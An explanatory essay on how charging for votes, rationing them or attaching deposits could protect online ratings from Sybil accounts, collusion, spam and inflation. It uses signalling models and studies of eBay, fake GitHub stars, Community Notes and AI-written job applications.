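# Charging for votes and rationing them: how scarcity can protect ratings from manipulation

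## Why does a free vote say so little?

Online marketplaces, app stores, discussion forums and ride services publish scores computed from the judgments of strangers. A vote is any recorded act of support or opposition that a site counts into a score, such as an upvote on a post, a star rating for a driver or an endorsement of a colleague. The rule for computing the score can be very simple. On the auction site eBay in 1999, buyers and sellers could rate each other +1, 0 or −1, and a user's score was the number of people who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one. Buyers relied on that score when they paid strangers in advance.

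Most sites let people vote for free. This brings in many votes, which is useful because a site cannot score an item that nobody rates. But free votes are also easy to fake and easy to give out of politeness. Economists and computer scientists have proposed making votes scarce, either by charging for each one or by giving each voter only a few. What scarcity might fix depends on how people corrupt free votes and how much information is lost as a result.

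### Sybil attacks, collusion and spam

People manipulate scores to raise their own or lower somebody else's. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) calls these self-promotion and slander. A site can rule out slander by counting only positive votes, but honest users then have no way to warn each other about a cheat.

Either aim is easier to reach with many accounts. In a Sybil attack, one person acts through many accounts that look like different people. Mohaisen and Kim estimate in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) that no more than about 1% of honest users vote on any one item, even a very popular one. On a recommendation site with 100,000 users, that is at most 1,000 votes, so one person with 1,001 accounts can outvote everybody else. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper on networks of computers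 that share work without a central server. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have nearly the same computing resources.

In collusion, several people coordinate their votes to move a score, or one of them pays the others to vote. On GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source software, users can give a project a star, and the star count is a rough measure of popularity. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes groups whose members star each other's projects, and a project that offered gifts to people who starred it. Every account in such a scheme may belong to a different real person, so even a perfect identity check would not detect the collusion. It is also hard to find circles of accounts that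 deal almost exclusively with each other. Hoffman and colleagues point out that the general problem is computationally intractable and that only rules of thumb exist.

Spam, which is unsolicited promotional material posted in bulk, spoils scores when the spammers or their software also vote. Digg, a site where users vote on links, relaunched in 2026 and closed again in March, a few months into its open trial. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) quotes the letter in which the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, explained why. Spammers had noticed that a link from Digg still helped a page's ranking on Google, and automated accounts arrived within hours. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and bought outside detection tools, but it still could not trust the votes.

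### What it means for a vote to carry information

An upvote is evidence that an item is good only if people are more likely to cast it when the item is good than when it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, one upvote multiplies the odds that the item is good by the ratio of those two probabilities.

If honest voters on a site upvote 60% of the good items they see and 20% of the bad ones, each upvote multiplies the odds that an item is good by 3. A reader who starts at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability, after one upvote and to 9 to 1 after two.

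If half of the accounts are fake and upvote everything, a good item gets upvotes from all of the fake accounts and 60% of the honest ones, or 80% of accounts overall. A bad item gets them from all of the fake accounts and 20% of the honest ones, or 60% overall. The factor falls to 80/60, or 1.33, so after one upvote, the reader who began at even odds puts the chance that the item is good at only 57%. About four of these upvotes provide as much evidence as one upvote would without the fake accounts.

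In general, if a share *f* of the accounts upvotes everything, and honest voters upvote good items with probability *p* and bad ones with probability *q*, the factor is

(*f* + (1 − *f*)*p*) / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*q*).

It slides towards 1, the value at which a vote means nothing, as *f* approaches 1.

| Who votes | Chance of an upvote if the item is good | Chance if it is bad | Factor per upvote |
|---|---|---|---|
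| Honest voters only | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Half the accounts upvote everything | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| Nine in ten accounts upvote everything | 96% | 92% | 1.04 |
| Half the accounts upvote only bad items | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

Readers who don't know about the fake accounts are worse off than the table suggests, because they keep multiplying the odds by 3 for each upvote. After ten upvotes they calculate odds of 59,049 to 1, when the true odds are below 18 to 1. Even 1.33 is too high when one person controls the fake accounts and uses them all to vote for a single item, because a thousand such votes reflect only one decision, which had nothing to do with quality.

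A withheld vote is just as informative when some accounts are fake, because fake accounts always vote. Among honest voters, 40% don't vote for a good item and 80% don't vote for a bad one, so a withheld vote halves the odds that the item is good. If half the accounts are fake, those figures fall to 20% and 40%, but the ratio is still one half. A site that shows only a count of upvotes discards this evidence.

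A fake share of one half is usually far too high for a whole site, but some individual projects exceed it. In GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024, He and colleagues found about 6 million stars that they suspect are fake. These never made up much more than 1% of the stars given in any month, but merchants sell fake stars in batches of 50 or 100 for delivery to one project. In July 2024, 16.66% of the projects that received at least 50 stars that month showed signs of a fake-star campaign. The criteria for a campaign include a month in which more than half of a project's new stars looked fake. One page offered a blockchain application that actually stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it, and at least 109 of the page's 111 stars were probably fake.

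These are suspicions. He and colleagues flagged accounts that starred one project and then went inactive, and clusters of accounts that starred the same projects within the same few weeks. Some honest users will behave like that by chance. Still, about 90% of the projects with suspected campaigns have since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample, so the method is clearly detecting more than chance behaviour.

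The malware page also illustrates the last row of the table. Most of the suspected fake stars promoted short-lived projects of that sort. If forgers work mainly for bad items, an upvote can become evidence *against* an item, and a reader would do better to avoid popular items. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026), a theoretical paper on seller ratings, studies a similar reversal, using the example of a platform that pays a bonus only to sellers who display five stars. As the bonus grows, more sellers find it worthwhile to manipulate their ratings to reach five, and a displayed five can come to imply lower quality than a 4.9. Buyers who understand this can give a five less weight, but they can't recover the lost information, because hardly any sellers still display 4.9.

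### Forgery and inflation

Votes can lose their information even without fake accounts. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) studied eBay's records from the first half of 1999. They took 36,233 items that were on offer on one day in February and sold, and looked for the buyer's first rating of the seller in the six weeks after each sale. Buyers gave one for about 52% of the sales, which was surprising because a rating helps future customers but not the person who writes it. More surprisingly, 99.1% of these ratings were positive, 0.3% were neutral, and only 0.6% were negative (111 of more than 18,000).

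Resnick and Zeckhauser doubt that nearly everyone was happy. They suggest that eBay's users had settled into a "high courtesy equilibrium", in which people praise each other because everyone else does, and say nothing when they have nothing nice to say. Buyers may also have feared retaliation, since sellers could rate them too. Sellers gave a negative rating 19.4% of the time after a buyer had complained, against 1.2% of the time overall. Buyers were also less likely to leave a neutral or negative rating when a satisfied seller had rated first (0.07% of cases) than when a satisfied seller had waited (0.81%). Neither comparison is conclusive, because a parcel that goes missing in the post annoys both sides, and a seller who is quick with praise may simply be good at dealing with customers.

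Resnick and Zeckhauser illustrate how such politeness could make votes less informative. Suppose one sale in ten goes badly. Negative ratings followed only 0.3% of all sales, so buyers would have left one after roughly 3% of the bad sales. A seller who cheated half the time could then expect about 30 positive ratings before the first negative one.

The ratings still had some predictive value. Resnick and Zeckhauser fitted a statistical model that used a seller's past ratings to estimate the chance of a neutral or negative rating on the next sale. The chance was 1.91% for a newcomer, 0.18% for a seller with 100 positive ratings and no complaints, and 0.53% for a seller with 100 positive ratings and three complaints. The last seller's risk was nearly three times the second's, but eBay's score subtracted complaints from positive ratings, so the two sellers scored 97 and 100. The model explained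 only a small part of why some sales went wrong, but much of what it did explain came from the rare complaints.

Suppose that polite but genuine voters upvote 99% of good items and 95% of bad ones. An upvote then multiplies the odds that an item is good by 1.04, the same as on a site where nine in ten accounts are fake. A downvote, which voters give to 1% of good items and 5% of bad ones, divides those odds by five.

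Free votes fail in two ways. One is forgery, in which people use Sybil accounts or collude to add votes that reflect nobody's honest opinion of the item. The other is inflation, in which real voters with real experience of the item habitually give high marks almost regardless of quality. Both can make an upvote equally uninformative, but they may need different remedies. For example, checking every user's passport would stop most Sybil attacks but would not reduce inflation.

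Ratings have become inflated on sites other than eBay. INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* summarises a study by Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joe Golden, who followed five online marketplaces for more than ten years and found that five-star ratings became more common without customers becoming more satisfied. *Two is better than one* (2026) attributes inflation to reluctance to hurt a seller and the exchange of favours between buyer and seller, the same motives that Resnick and Zeckhauser suspected. On a ride platform examined in *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), about 93% of ratings use the top two of five marks, whose French labels translate as "extraordinary" and "perfect". Even so, that scale is much more informative than the platform's original two-option scale, under which ratings had an explanatory power of just 0.5% for later ride quality. Inflation therefore depends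 partly on which answers a site offers, and a site can change those without charging anyone.

### Ways to make a vote scarce

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing to send it and nobody can check it. A free vote from an unknown account closely fits that description. Designers can instead make voters give up money, effort, reputation points or another vote for each extra vote they cast. Signalling theory, the branch of economics that studies actions insincere people would not find worthwhile, covers when such a sacrifice makes a vote believable.

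- A fee takes money for each vote and keeps it, whatever the vote turns out to be worth.
- Effort takes time, attention or computing power instead of money, as when a site makes a voter's computer solve a puzzle before it accepts the vote.
- A charge in reputation takes points that the voter earned earlier on the same site, so newcomers have little or nothing to spend.
- A vote budget gives each voter a fixed number of votes or credits, so that using one here means not using it elsewhere.
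- A deposit puts money or reputation at risk with the vote, and the voter gets it back or forfeits it according to a later test.
- A costly account charges people once, when they join, and leaves each later vote free.

Real sites mix these. By the time of Resnick and Zeckhauser's study, eBay asked anyone who registered with a free webmail address for a credit card number. It might notice if the same number was used again, which made second accounts harder to open. In February 2000, eBay began letting only the seller and the winning bidder rate each other, so people could no longer praise a friend without first completing a sale with them or staging one.

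All of these schemes can be compared by their attack cost, the least an attacker must spend to move a score by a given amount. Suppose an attacker wants 100 extra upvotes on one item, and the site allows each account one vote per item. If accounts are free and each vote costs 10 cents, the attack costs $10 per item. If each account costs $5 and votes are free, the first attack costs $500, but the attacker can then use the same 100 accounts on every other item for free.

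## When does a cost make an endorsement believable?

A charge of 10 cents per vote makes an attack more expensive. Whether it also makes the remaining votes more believable depends on who is still willing to pay and on how much people could learn from the votes when they were free, which is sometimes a fair amount.

### What a free message can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a free message about it. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. In the version most applied work uses, the sender knows a number *t*, such as the quality of a restaurant, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. The receiver picks a number *a* and wants it to equal *t*. The sender wants it to be somewhat higher, at *t* + *b*, perhaps because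 the owner is a friend. Each loses the square of the distance between *a* and the number they wanted.

Suppose *b* is 1. If the receiver took every message literally, a sender who knew the restaurant was a 6 would report a 7. The receiver would learn to subtract 1, the sender would start reporting an 8, and before long the numbers would be useless.

Vaguer messages can still be believable. Suppose the sender can say only "poor" or "good", and the receiver takes "poor" to mean anything from 0 to 3 and "good" anything from 3 to 10. The receiver's best choices are the midpoints, 1.5 and 6.5. A sender who knows that the restaurant is a 2 would like the receiver to choose 3, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so the sender truthfully says "poor". A sender who knows that it is a 4 would like 5, and says "good". The boundary has to be at 3 because a sender who knows that the restaurant is a 3 wants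 4, exactly halfway between the two choices.

This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing behaviour alone. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender reveals only which interval the number lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist.) In the restaurant version, each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, which limits how many fit between 0 and 10. A bias of 0.1 allows at most seven intervals, and a bias of 1 allows two. At 2.5 or above there is only one interval, so the message carries no information.

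Because the intervals get longer towards the top, the highest grade is the least precise. With a bias of 1, the sender calls 70% of restaurants "good". Slightly biased voters will therefore produce top-heavy ratings even if nobody is fooled by them. On eBay in 1999, 99.1% of ratings were positive. Taken literally, the model would produce a top grade covering that share of cases only with a bias of about 2.46, just below the point where communication breaks down.

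Even when interests are close, there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to choose messages carefully. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), if one side's gain is the other's loss, cheap talk never leaves either side better off than babbling does. According to the same notes, a sender who wants the same decision whatever the truth is can be informative only if every message he ever sends serves him equally well. Someone who is paid for each upvote he casts prefers voting to abstaining, so a reader learns nothing from his free vote.

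### Spence's condition

A costly signal is an action that is credible because it would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the quality or belief it conveys. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when education could be such a signal to employers who can't observe an applicant's productivity.

In his example, workers in Group I produce 1 and workers in Group II produce 2. Education does not make them more productive. A level *y* of education costs a member of Group I *y* in money and trouble, but costs a member of Group II only *y*/2. Employers believe that anyone with at least *y\** of education belongs to Group II, so they pay those workers 2 and everyone else 1. Since pay rises only at *y\**, each worker chooses either 0 or *y\**.

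Members of Group I will skip education if 1 > 2 − *y\**. Members of Group II will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** lies between 1 and 2. The employers' belief is then correct, so they have no reason to change it. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types of people act differently and so reveal which type they are.

Spence's "critical assumption" is that the signal, education, costs less for more productive workers. If it cost everyone the same, everyone in the model would respond to the same wages in the same way. The assumption is necessary but not sufficient for education to distinguish the two groups. If people could acquire education only in lumps of 1 or 3 units, 1 unit would be too little to deter the less productive workers and 3 would be too much for the more productive ones.

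Separation can also waste education and leave both groups worse off. A requirement of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, so the extra education is wasted. If the two groups are equally large and employers can't tell them apart, everyone earns the average, 1.5. With signalling, Group I earns 1. Group II earns 2 but has paid more than 0.5 for education, so it also ends up with less than 1.5. Signalling can help Group II only if its members are a minority, because only then is the average wage they would otherwise receive below 1.5.

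The model also has pooling equilibria, in which all types act alike. Suppose that employers take anyone with less than 0.4 units of education to be unproductive, and pay everyone else the average wage of 1.5. Both groups will then get exactly 0.4 units. Employers learn nothing about any worker from the requirement, yet a worker who didn't meet it would be worse off. A small charge for votes could work the same way, with readers ignoring unpaid votes and everyone paying.

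### The honest endorser and the paid promoter

Unlike with diplomas, sites usually charge everybody the same price for an endorsement, so the charge can separate people only if they benefit differently from endorsing.

Suppose that endorsing a good item is worth 5 to an honest endorser, who likes helping others find it, and endorsing a bad one is worth 2, perhaps as a favour to its maker. The endorser pays for both endorsements if the charge is below 2 and for neither if it is above 5. If the charge is between 2 and 5, the endorser endorses only the good item, which is the separating equilibrium that a site's operators want. Such a charge reduces ratings inflation because people stop giving praise that they don't much care about.

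If a paid promoter gains 20 from endorsing a bad item, the charge must exceed 20 to stop him. But the honest endorser stops endorsing at a charge of 5, so any charge that stops the promoter also stops the honest endorser.

The size of the charge still matters. Suppose 100 people see each item, of whom 90 are honest endorsers and 10 are promoters who endorse only bad items. The last column of the table gives the factor by which one endorsement multiplies the odds that an item is good.

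| Charge per endorsement | Who endorses a good item | Who endorses a bad item | Factor per endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 90 honest endorsers | 90 honest endorsers and 10 promoters | 0.9 |
| Between 2 and 5 | 90 honest endorsers | 10 promoters | 9 |
| Between 5 and 20 | Nobody | 10 promoters | 0 |
| Above 20 | Nobody | Nobody | No endorsements |

A charge of 3 works very well here although it doesn't deter a single promoter, because it stops the honest endorsers from praising bad items. This depends on promoters being rare. If they were half of the crowd, a charge of 3 would bring 50 endorsements to a good item and 50 to a bad one, and an endorsement would mean nothing. A charge of 6 is worse than no charge at all, since only promoters pay it and every endorsement is then proof that the item is bad. (There is a more general theorem to the effect that voting costs favour attackers.)

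The example is harsh on flat charges because it assumes that the promoter gains 20 from a single endorsement. If he needed seven endorsements to gain 20, a charge of 3 for each would cost him 21, and he would give up. A flat charge may therefore be better at deterring people who must vote many times than someone who gains a lot from one false endorsement.

### Burned money

Economists use the term burned money for a cost that a sender incurs publicly and that benefits nobody. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2005), Navin Kartik calls it "non-discriminatory" because burning $3 costs every type of sender $3, whereas the cost of education in Spence's model varies from person to person. A flat fee for votes is non-discriminatory in the same sense, although the site keeps the money.

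In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2000), David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks added burned money to Crawford and Sobel's model and showed that it can reveal the sender's information completely. In the restaurant example, keep the bias at 1 and suppose that the sender has to burn 2 points for each point of quality claimed, so that claiming a 7 means burning 14. A sender who exaggerates by *d* burns an extra 2*d*. If the receiver believes the claim, the choice moves up by *d*, and its distance from what the sender wanted changes from 1 to 1 − *d*. The sender's loss from that distance changes from 1 to (1 − *d*)², or 1 − 2*d* + *d*². After the extra 2*d* burned is included, exaggerating leaves the sender worse off by *d*², so the sender does best to tell the truth. For a bias of *b*, the required rate is 2*b* per point.

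All senders face the same prices, but those who know of better restaurants want the receiver to choose higher numbers, so they are willing to burn more. For a similar reason, the honest endorser in the earlier example pays 3 for a good item but not for a bad one.

The sender loses more from such precision than the receiver gains. With a bias of 1, the sender burns 10 points on average and loses 1 more because the receiver still chooses a lower number than the sender would like, for a total of 11. If the sender used only the words "poor" and "good", the sender would lose about 4.1 points and the receiver about 3.1. Burning money reduces the receiver's loss to zero, a gain of about 3 points, but leaves the sender almost 7 points worse off. Consistent with this, Karamychev and Visser (2011), in *An Optimal Signaling Equilibrium*, found that senders who could choose among all the equilibria of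 this game would often burn nothing and would never burn enough to reveal the number exactly.

Senders can also combine money and words. Austen-Smith and Banks claimed that any cheap-talk equilibrium can be modified so that senders with the highest numbers reveal them exactly by burning money, while the rest still use as many different words as before. Kartik's *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2005) shows that their proof omits an indirect effect from a derivative. The claim holds under a regularity condition, which the restaurant example satisfies. Without that condition, Kartik could show only that the modification works if the remaining senders use one fewer word. Full revelation through burned money is possible either way.

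Kartik also shows that if cheap talk would be uninformative by itself, the option of burning money can't make it informative, except in special cases that depend on exact parameter values. And as the maximum a sender can burn shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium approaches one with cheap talk alone. A site that charges a cent for votes on products worth thousands of dollars should therefore not expect the fee to make anyone much more believable, although the fee may still add up for someone who votes a million times.

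### Money against words in the laboratory

These models have many equilibria, so theory alone can't predict whether people will use money or words. In *Money talks?*, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) had 220 participants in Amsterdam play a version of the restaurant game for 45 rounds, for real money. In the main treatments, senders saw a number from 0 to 10, then chose a free message and an amount to burn, from 0 to 100 points. Receivers saw both, then picked a number. The sender's bias was 1, 2 or 4, depending on the group.

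Most senders relied on words, and the words conveyed more than theory predicts. The table shows the correlation between the true number and the receiver's choice over the last 20 rounds, where 1 means perfect communication and 0 means none. It also shows how often senders burned anything when their number was above 7.5, the range where they burned most often.

| Sender's bias | Correlation in the best cheap-talk equilibrium | Correlation in the experiment | Senders with high numbers who burned anything |
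|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 38% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 42% |

Senders exaggerated, and receivers discounted their claims. This worked until the claims reached the top of the scale. A sender with a 9 and a bias of 4 could not claim more than a sender with a 7, because both were already claiming a 10. At that point some senders began to burn money, though far less than full revelation would require.

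Burning points did make claims somewhat more credible. Among senders who claimed more than 9, each point burned was associated with 0.54 points less exaggeration when the bias was 1 and 0.15 points less when it was 4. Receivers noticed this and marked down claims less when the sender had burned points. Burning seems to have raised earnings only for senders with high numbers. With a bias of 4, those senders earned 7.9 points per round if they burned something and 5.5 if they didn't. Senders with numbers between 5 and 7.5 earned 24.1 if they burned something and 35.2 if they didn't. Senders chose whether to burn points, so these gaps may partly reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't.

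De Haan and colleagues tested whether participants understood how to use burned money by having a group of 40 communicate only by burning for the first 20 rounds. The participants managed it, burning about 1.1 points per point of quality in the second half of those rounds, though theory predicted 2. Once free messages became available in round 21, they largely stopped burning. The best-fitting model assumed that senders dislike lying, and dislike bigger lies more.

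Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021), in *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, found that free communication can also leave people better off than costly communication. They had 200 participants in Düsseldorf play 15 rounds of a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate. Half of the players, chosen at random each round, were cooperators, who did best by cooperating if their partner cooperated too. The others were defectors, who always earned more by not cooperating. Players didn't know their partner's type. In some sessions they could promise at no charge to cooperate, in others they could do so for a fee of 3 points, and in the rest they could not communicate. The promises weren't binding.

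In theory, free promises are useless because defectors will make them too. A fee should help, because a defector has less to gain from a false promise than a cooperator has from a true one. In the best equilibrium, cooperators earn an average of 30 points without communication or with free promises, and 32 with the fee. They actually earned 21.7 without communication, 30.8 with free promises and 26.8 with the fee.

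| | Cooperators who promised | Defectors who promised | Factor per promise | Pairs of cooperators who both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free promises | 82% | 43% | 1.9 | 81% |
| Fee of 3 points | 49% | 4% | 12 | 63% |

As Spence's theory would suggest, the fee drove out nearly all the false promises and made the remaining promises more informative, raising the factor by which a promise multiplied the odds of facing a cooperator from 1.9 to about 12. But it also deterred many cooperators from making promises, and they then failed to recognise each other. The fees explain only about 1.5 points of the 4-point difference in earnings, since about half the cooperators paid 3 points. The rest must come from what people did after a promise was or wasn't made.

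Free promises worked because more than half of the defectors passed up the chance to make a false one, although it would have earned them money. Kirchsteiger and colleagues explain this with a model in which half of all people keep any promise they make. That may be reasonable for laboratory participants facing one other person, but it poorly describes somebody who sells GitHub stars in batches of 100, and it doesn't apply at all to software that casts votes. The experiment is better evidence about inflation and casual dishonesty, where the goodwill lost by charging may outweigh the benefit.

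### Petitions and protests

Someone reading votes usually sees only a total, although voters differ in what they know and how much they care. Susanne Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) models this situation in politics. In the model, citizens have private experience of how well a policy works and can take part in a political action, such as a petition or demonstration, at some cost to themselves. A political leader observes how many do so and decides whether to change the policy.

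Moderates in the model take part only if their experience of the policy is bad, so their participation is informative. Extremists want the policy changed whatever their experience, so they take part either way. The leader can't tell the two groups apart, but can subtract the expected number of extremists from the turnout and change the policy if the remainder is large enough.

Suppose 2,000 people in a city oppose a new road on principle, and everyone else will sign a petition against it only if the noise really bothers them. The mayor can subtract 2,000 from the number of signatures to estimate how many others the noise bothers, which is about 100 if 2,100 people sign and about 7,000 if 9,000 sign. This estimate would be less reliable if signing took one click, because people with trivial complaints would sign too. If protesting meant losing a week's wages, perhaps only the 2,000 would turn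 up, and the mayor would learn nothing about the noise.

Like the paid promoter, the extremists pay almost any price. The mayor can subtract their signatures because their number is roughly known and changes little between petitions. On a website, an attacker chooses how many accounts to use, so readers don't know how much to subtract.

Cost can also discourage people from taking part. A protester bears the whole cost of protesting but shares the benefit of a better policy with everyone, so people are tempted to free-ride by staying at home and letting others go. Lohmann showed that self-interested people may still take part, because their participation could tip the leader's decision. *Costly Communication in Groups* uses a model and an experiment to study people who pay both to send and to receive messages. Those with the best information send and those with the worst receive. In the model,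 a similar temptation to free-ride keeps the exchange of information below the ideal level. Participants in the experiment sent more than predicted when costs were high, and the cost of receiving did more harm than the cost of sending, the reverse of the prediction. Voting fees don't change the cost of receiving information, except that readers may have fewer votes to look through.

### Whether honest signals must be wasteful

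The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in *Mate Selection* (1975) that ornaments such as the peacock's tail are reliable signs of quality because they are a handicap that only a vigorous male can survive. Many biologists were sceptical until Alan Grafen published *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990), a mathematical model in which honest signalling is stable if a larger ornament costs a weak male more than it costs a strong one. Grafen presented this as a vindication of Zahavi, and the "handicap principle" became the textbook explanation of honest signals.

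Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó dispute this in *The Handicap Principle* (2020), arguing that Grafen's model does not support the claim that waste makes signals honest. The model requires costs to differ between strong and weak males, much like Spence's assumption about education. An honest signal can cost little or nothing, provided that a dishonest one would be costly to its sender.

Spence's example already suggests this, since a requirement of 1.1 units of education works as well as one of 1.9. The difference is larger for endorsements. Suppose a site charges nothing to endorse an item but fines the endorser 25 if the item turns out to be bad. The promoter would gain 20 and lose 25, so he doesn't endorse it. The honest endorser keeps the full 5 from endorsing a good item and would lose 23 by endorsing a bad one. The fine therefore deters the promoter without deterring the honest endorser,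 which no flat charge could do, and nobody pays it unless someone makes a mistake. But someone has to find out later whether the item was bad, and an honest endorser who makes a mistake gets the same fine.

The reluctance to lie in the two experiments is also a cost of this sort, because only people who make false claims bear it. This helps explain how free messages could be so informative.

### Effort after AI learned to write

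Effort long helped make reviews and applications believable, because writing a careful one took time, and less of it for someone who knew the subject. That changed when large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became able to write a tailored text in seconds.

Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where workers bid for short contracts, in *Making Talk Cheap*. According to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes and have little besides the bids to judge applicants by. Galdin and Silbert measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring was a sign of ability, and employers were willing to pay more for workers who did it. Afterwards, tailoring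 was far less informative about a worker's ability.

They also estimated a model of the market and used it to simulate hiring if applications revealed nothing about ability. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before language models, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case rather than a record of actual hiring, but it indicates how much employers had been learning from a few paragraphs of text.

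Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site using the launch of its own AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access to the tool sent more closely tailored letters and got more replies from employers. Those who had written poorly before improved the most. Across the market, however, the correlation between tailoring and replies fell by about half, although only a minority of applications used the tool.

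Spence's arithmetic helps explain why. If a tool halved the cost of education for both groups, employers could double the requirement, to somewhere between 2 and 4, and still tell the groups apart. But if the tool made the cost equal for both groups, no requirement would separate them. An AI system that helps weak writers most closes the gap in cost that made a good letter informative. Employers also can't easily raise the requirement, because there is a limit to how closely a letter can fit a job.

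The effect may depend on which parts of a letter the software improves. *Labor market signals* (2026) also finds that language models improved letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but this did not lead to more interviews. The gains were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly, but that helps only as long as recruiters can tell which letters people wrote.

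A site that asks voters to justify their votes in writing relies on the same kind of effort, and should expect the same loss. Limits on quantity are harder for software to remove. Cui and colleagues note that Freelancer limits how many applications a worker can send, so each one uses up part of the allowance however little work went into it. Preference signals, the few tokens that some job applicants can attach to their favourite applications, rely on the same idea. Meanwhile, employers on Freelancer began to rely more on workers' past reviews, which makes a good review more valuable to honest workers and to anyone thinking of buying a fake one.

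## What does it cost to fake votes, and which cost can be raised?

An attack on a score is profitable when the attacker's gain exceeds the attack cost. If a higher rating would earn a seller another $500 in profit and the fake votes cost $100, the seller gains $400 by buying them. A site can make the attack unprofitable by raising the attack cost above $500, but its operators first need to know what the $100 pays for.

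To fake votes, an attacker needs accounts and has to cast the votes, and sometimes he must also prepare once, for example by building software. Researchers have estimated these costs for a fact-checking system, a ranking of AI models and a marketplace where software buys services. The largest cost differs among the three systems, so a charge that protects one may do little for another.

### Ten ratings on X

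Community Notes lets volunteers on the social network X write short notes on misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other support it, so a majority alone isn't enough.

X's software does this by fitting a simple equation to all the ratings:

rating ≈ average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

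Viewpoints are positions on a single scale, which in practice mostly captures political orientation. The last term can account for support from one side but not from both, so a note's helpfulness value stays low unless both sides like it. X typically displays a note when that value exceeds 0.40.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would cost to fake this kind of agreement with accounts whose past ratings make them look like political opponents. The researchers ran simulations on X's published records and did not touch the live system. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes.

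Fewer than ten extra ratings were enough to lift a recent note of below-median helpfulness over the threshold in up to 10.7% of cases. That figure assumes that the attacker's accounts can occupy any position on the scale. With the narrower range of positions that the simulated accounts actually reached, it was 7.0%. Ten ratings were never enough for a note that scored low enough for X to label it unhelpful, so the danger is mainly to mediocre notes.

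The attack cost is then

*P* + *n* × *k* × *A* + *n* × *V*,

where *P* is the cost of preparation, *n* the number of ratings that must count, *k* the number of accounts needed for each of them, *A* the price of an account and *V* the price of casting a rating. Selvam and colleagues put preparation at roughly nothing, because X publishes its code and data and the necessary computing is nearly free. An account costs about $3 a month, the price of a cheap prepaid phone plan, because X requires raters to have a number from a trusted carrier. A rating takes about ten seconds, which is worth 5 cents at California's minimum wage. Any account can rate any note, so *k* is 1, and ten ratings cost

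$0 + 10 × 1 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50.

Accounts make up 98% of the attack cost. Doubling the price of a rating would add 50 cents, while doubling the price of an account would add $30.

The estimate is rough and omits two costs that could matter. In the simulation, each account first rated 100 other notes to establish a viewpoint. Doing that by hand for ten accounts would take 1,000 ratings, or about $50 at the same wage, although software could make it much cheaper. Accounts must also be six months old before they can rate. An attacker who had to keep ten phone plans running for that long would pay $180. Both costs grow with the number of accounts, so they strengthen the conclusion that an attacker pays mostly for accounts.

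Selvam and colleagues considered how X could raise each term, and found a drawback to all but one.

| Term | How to raise it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation (*P*) | Stop publishing the code and ratings | Outsiders could no longer check the system |
| Price of an account (*A*) | Demand older accounts or stricter phone checks | Legitimate contributors would be unable to join |
| Price of a rating (*V*) | Add CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be hard for software | Fewer and slower ratings, while false posts spread |
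| Ratings needed (*n*) | Raise the threshold, or wait for more ratings | Good notes would appear later or not at all |
| Accounts per counted rating (*k*) | Rely on a random sample of raters | None comparable |

They also considered placing viewpoints on several scales instead of one, which might make agreement harder to fake. But the software could then mistake agreement between people with different tastes in humour for agreement between political opponents.

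### Counting a random sample

Suppose X relied on the ratings of a random 1% of accounts for each note. An attacker who wants ten ratings to count would need about 1,000 accounts to expect ten in the sample. At $3 each, those accounts would cost $3,000, instead of $30 for ten accounts without sampling. The attacker would still have only about a 54% chance of getting ten or more into the sample. A 95% chance would require about 1,570 accounts, which would cost about $4,700.

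This works only if honest votes do not become scarcer at the same rate. Suppose a site has 100,000 honest users, 1% of whom vote on a typical item. An attacker can match their 1,000 votes with 1,000 accounts. If the site discarded 99% of all votes at random, about ten honest votes and ten of the attacker's would remain, so he would still need only 1,000 accounts.

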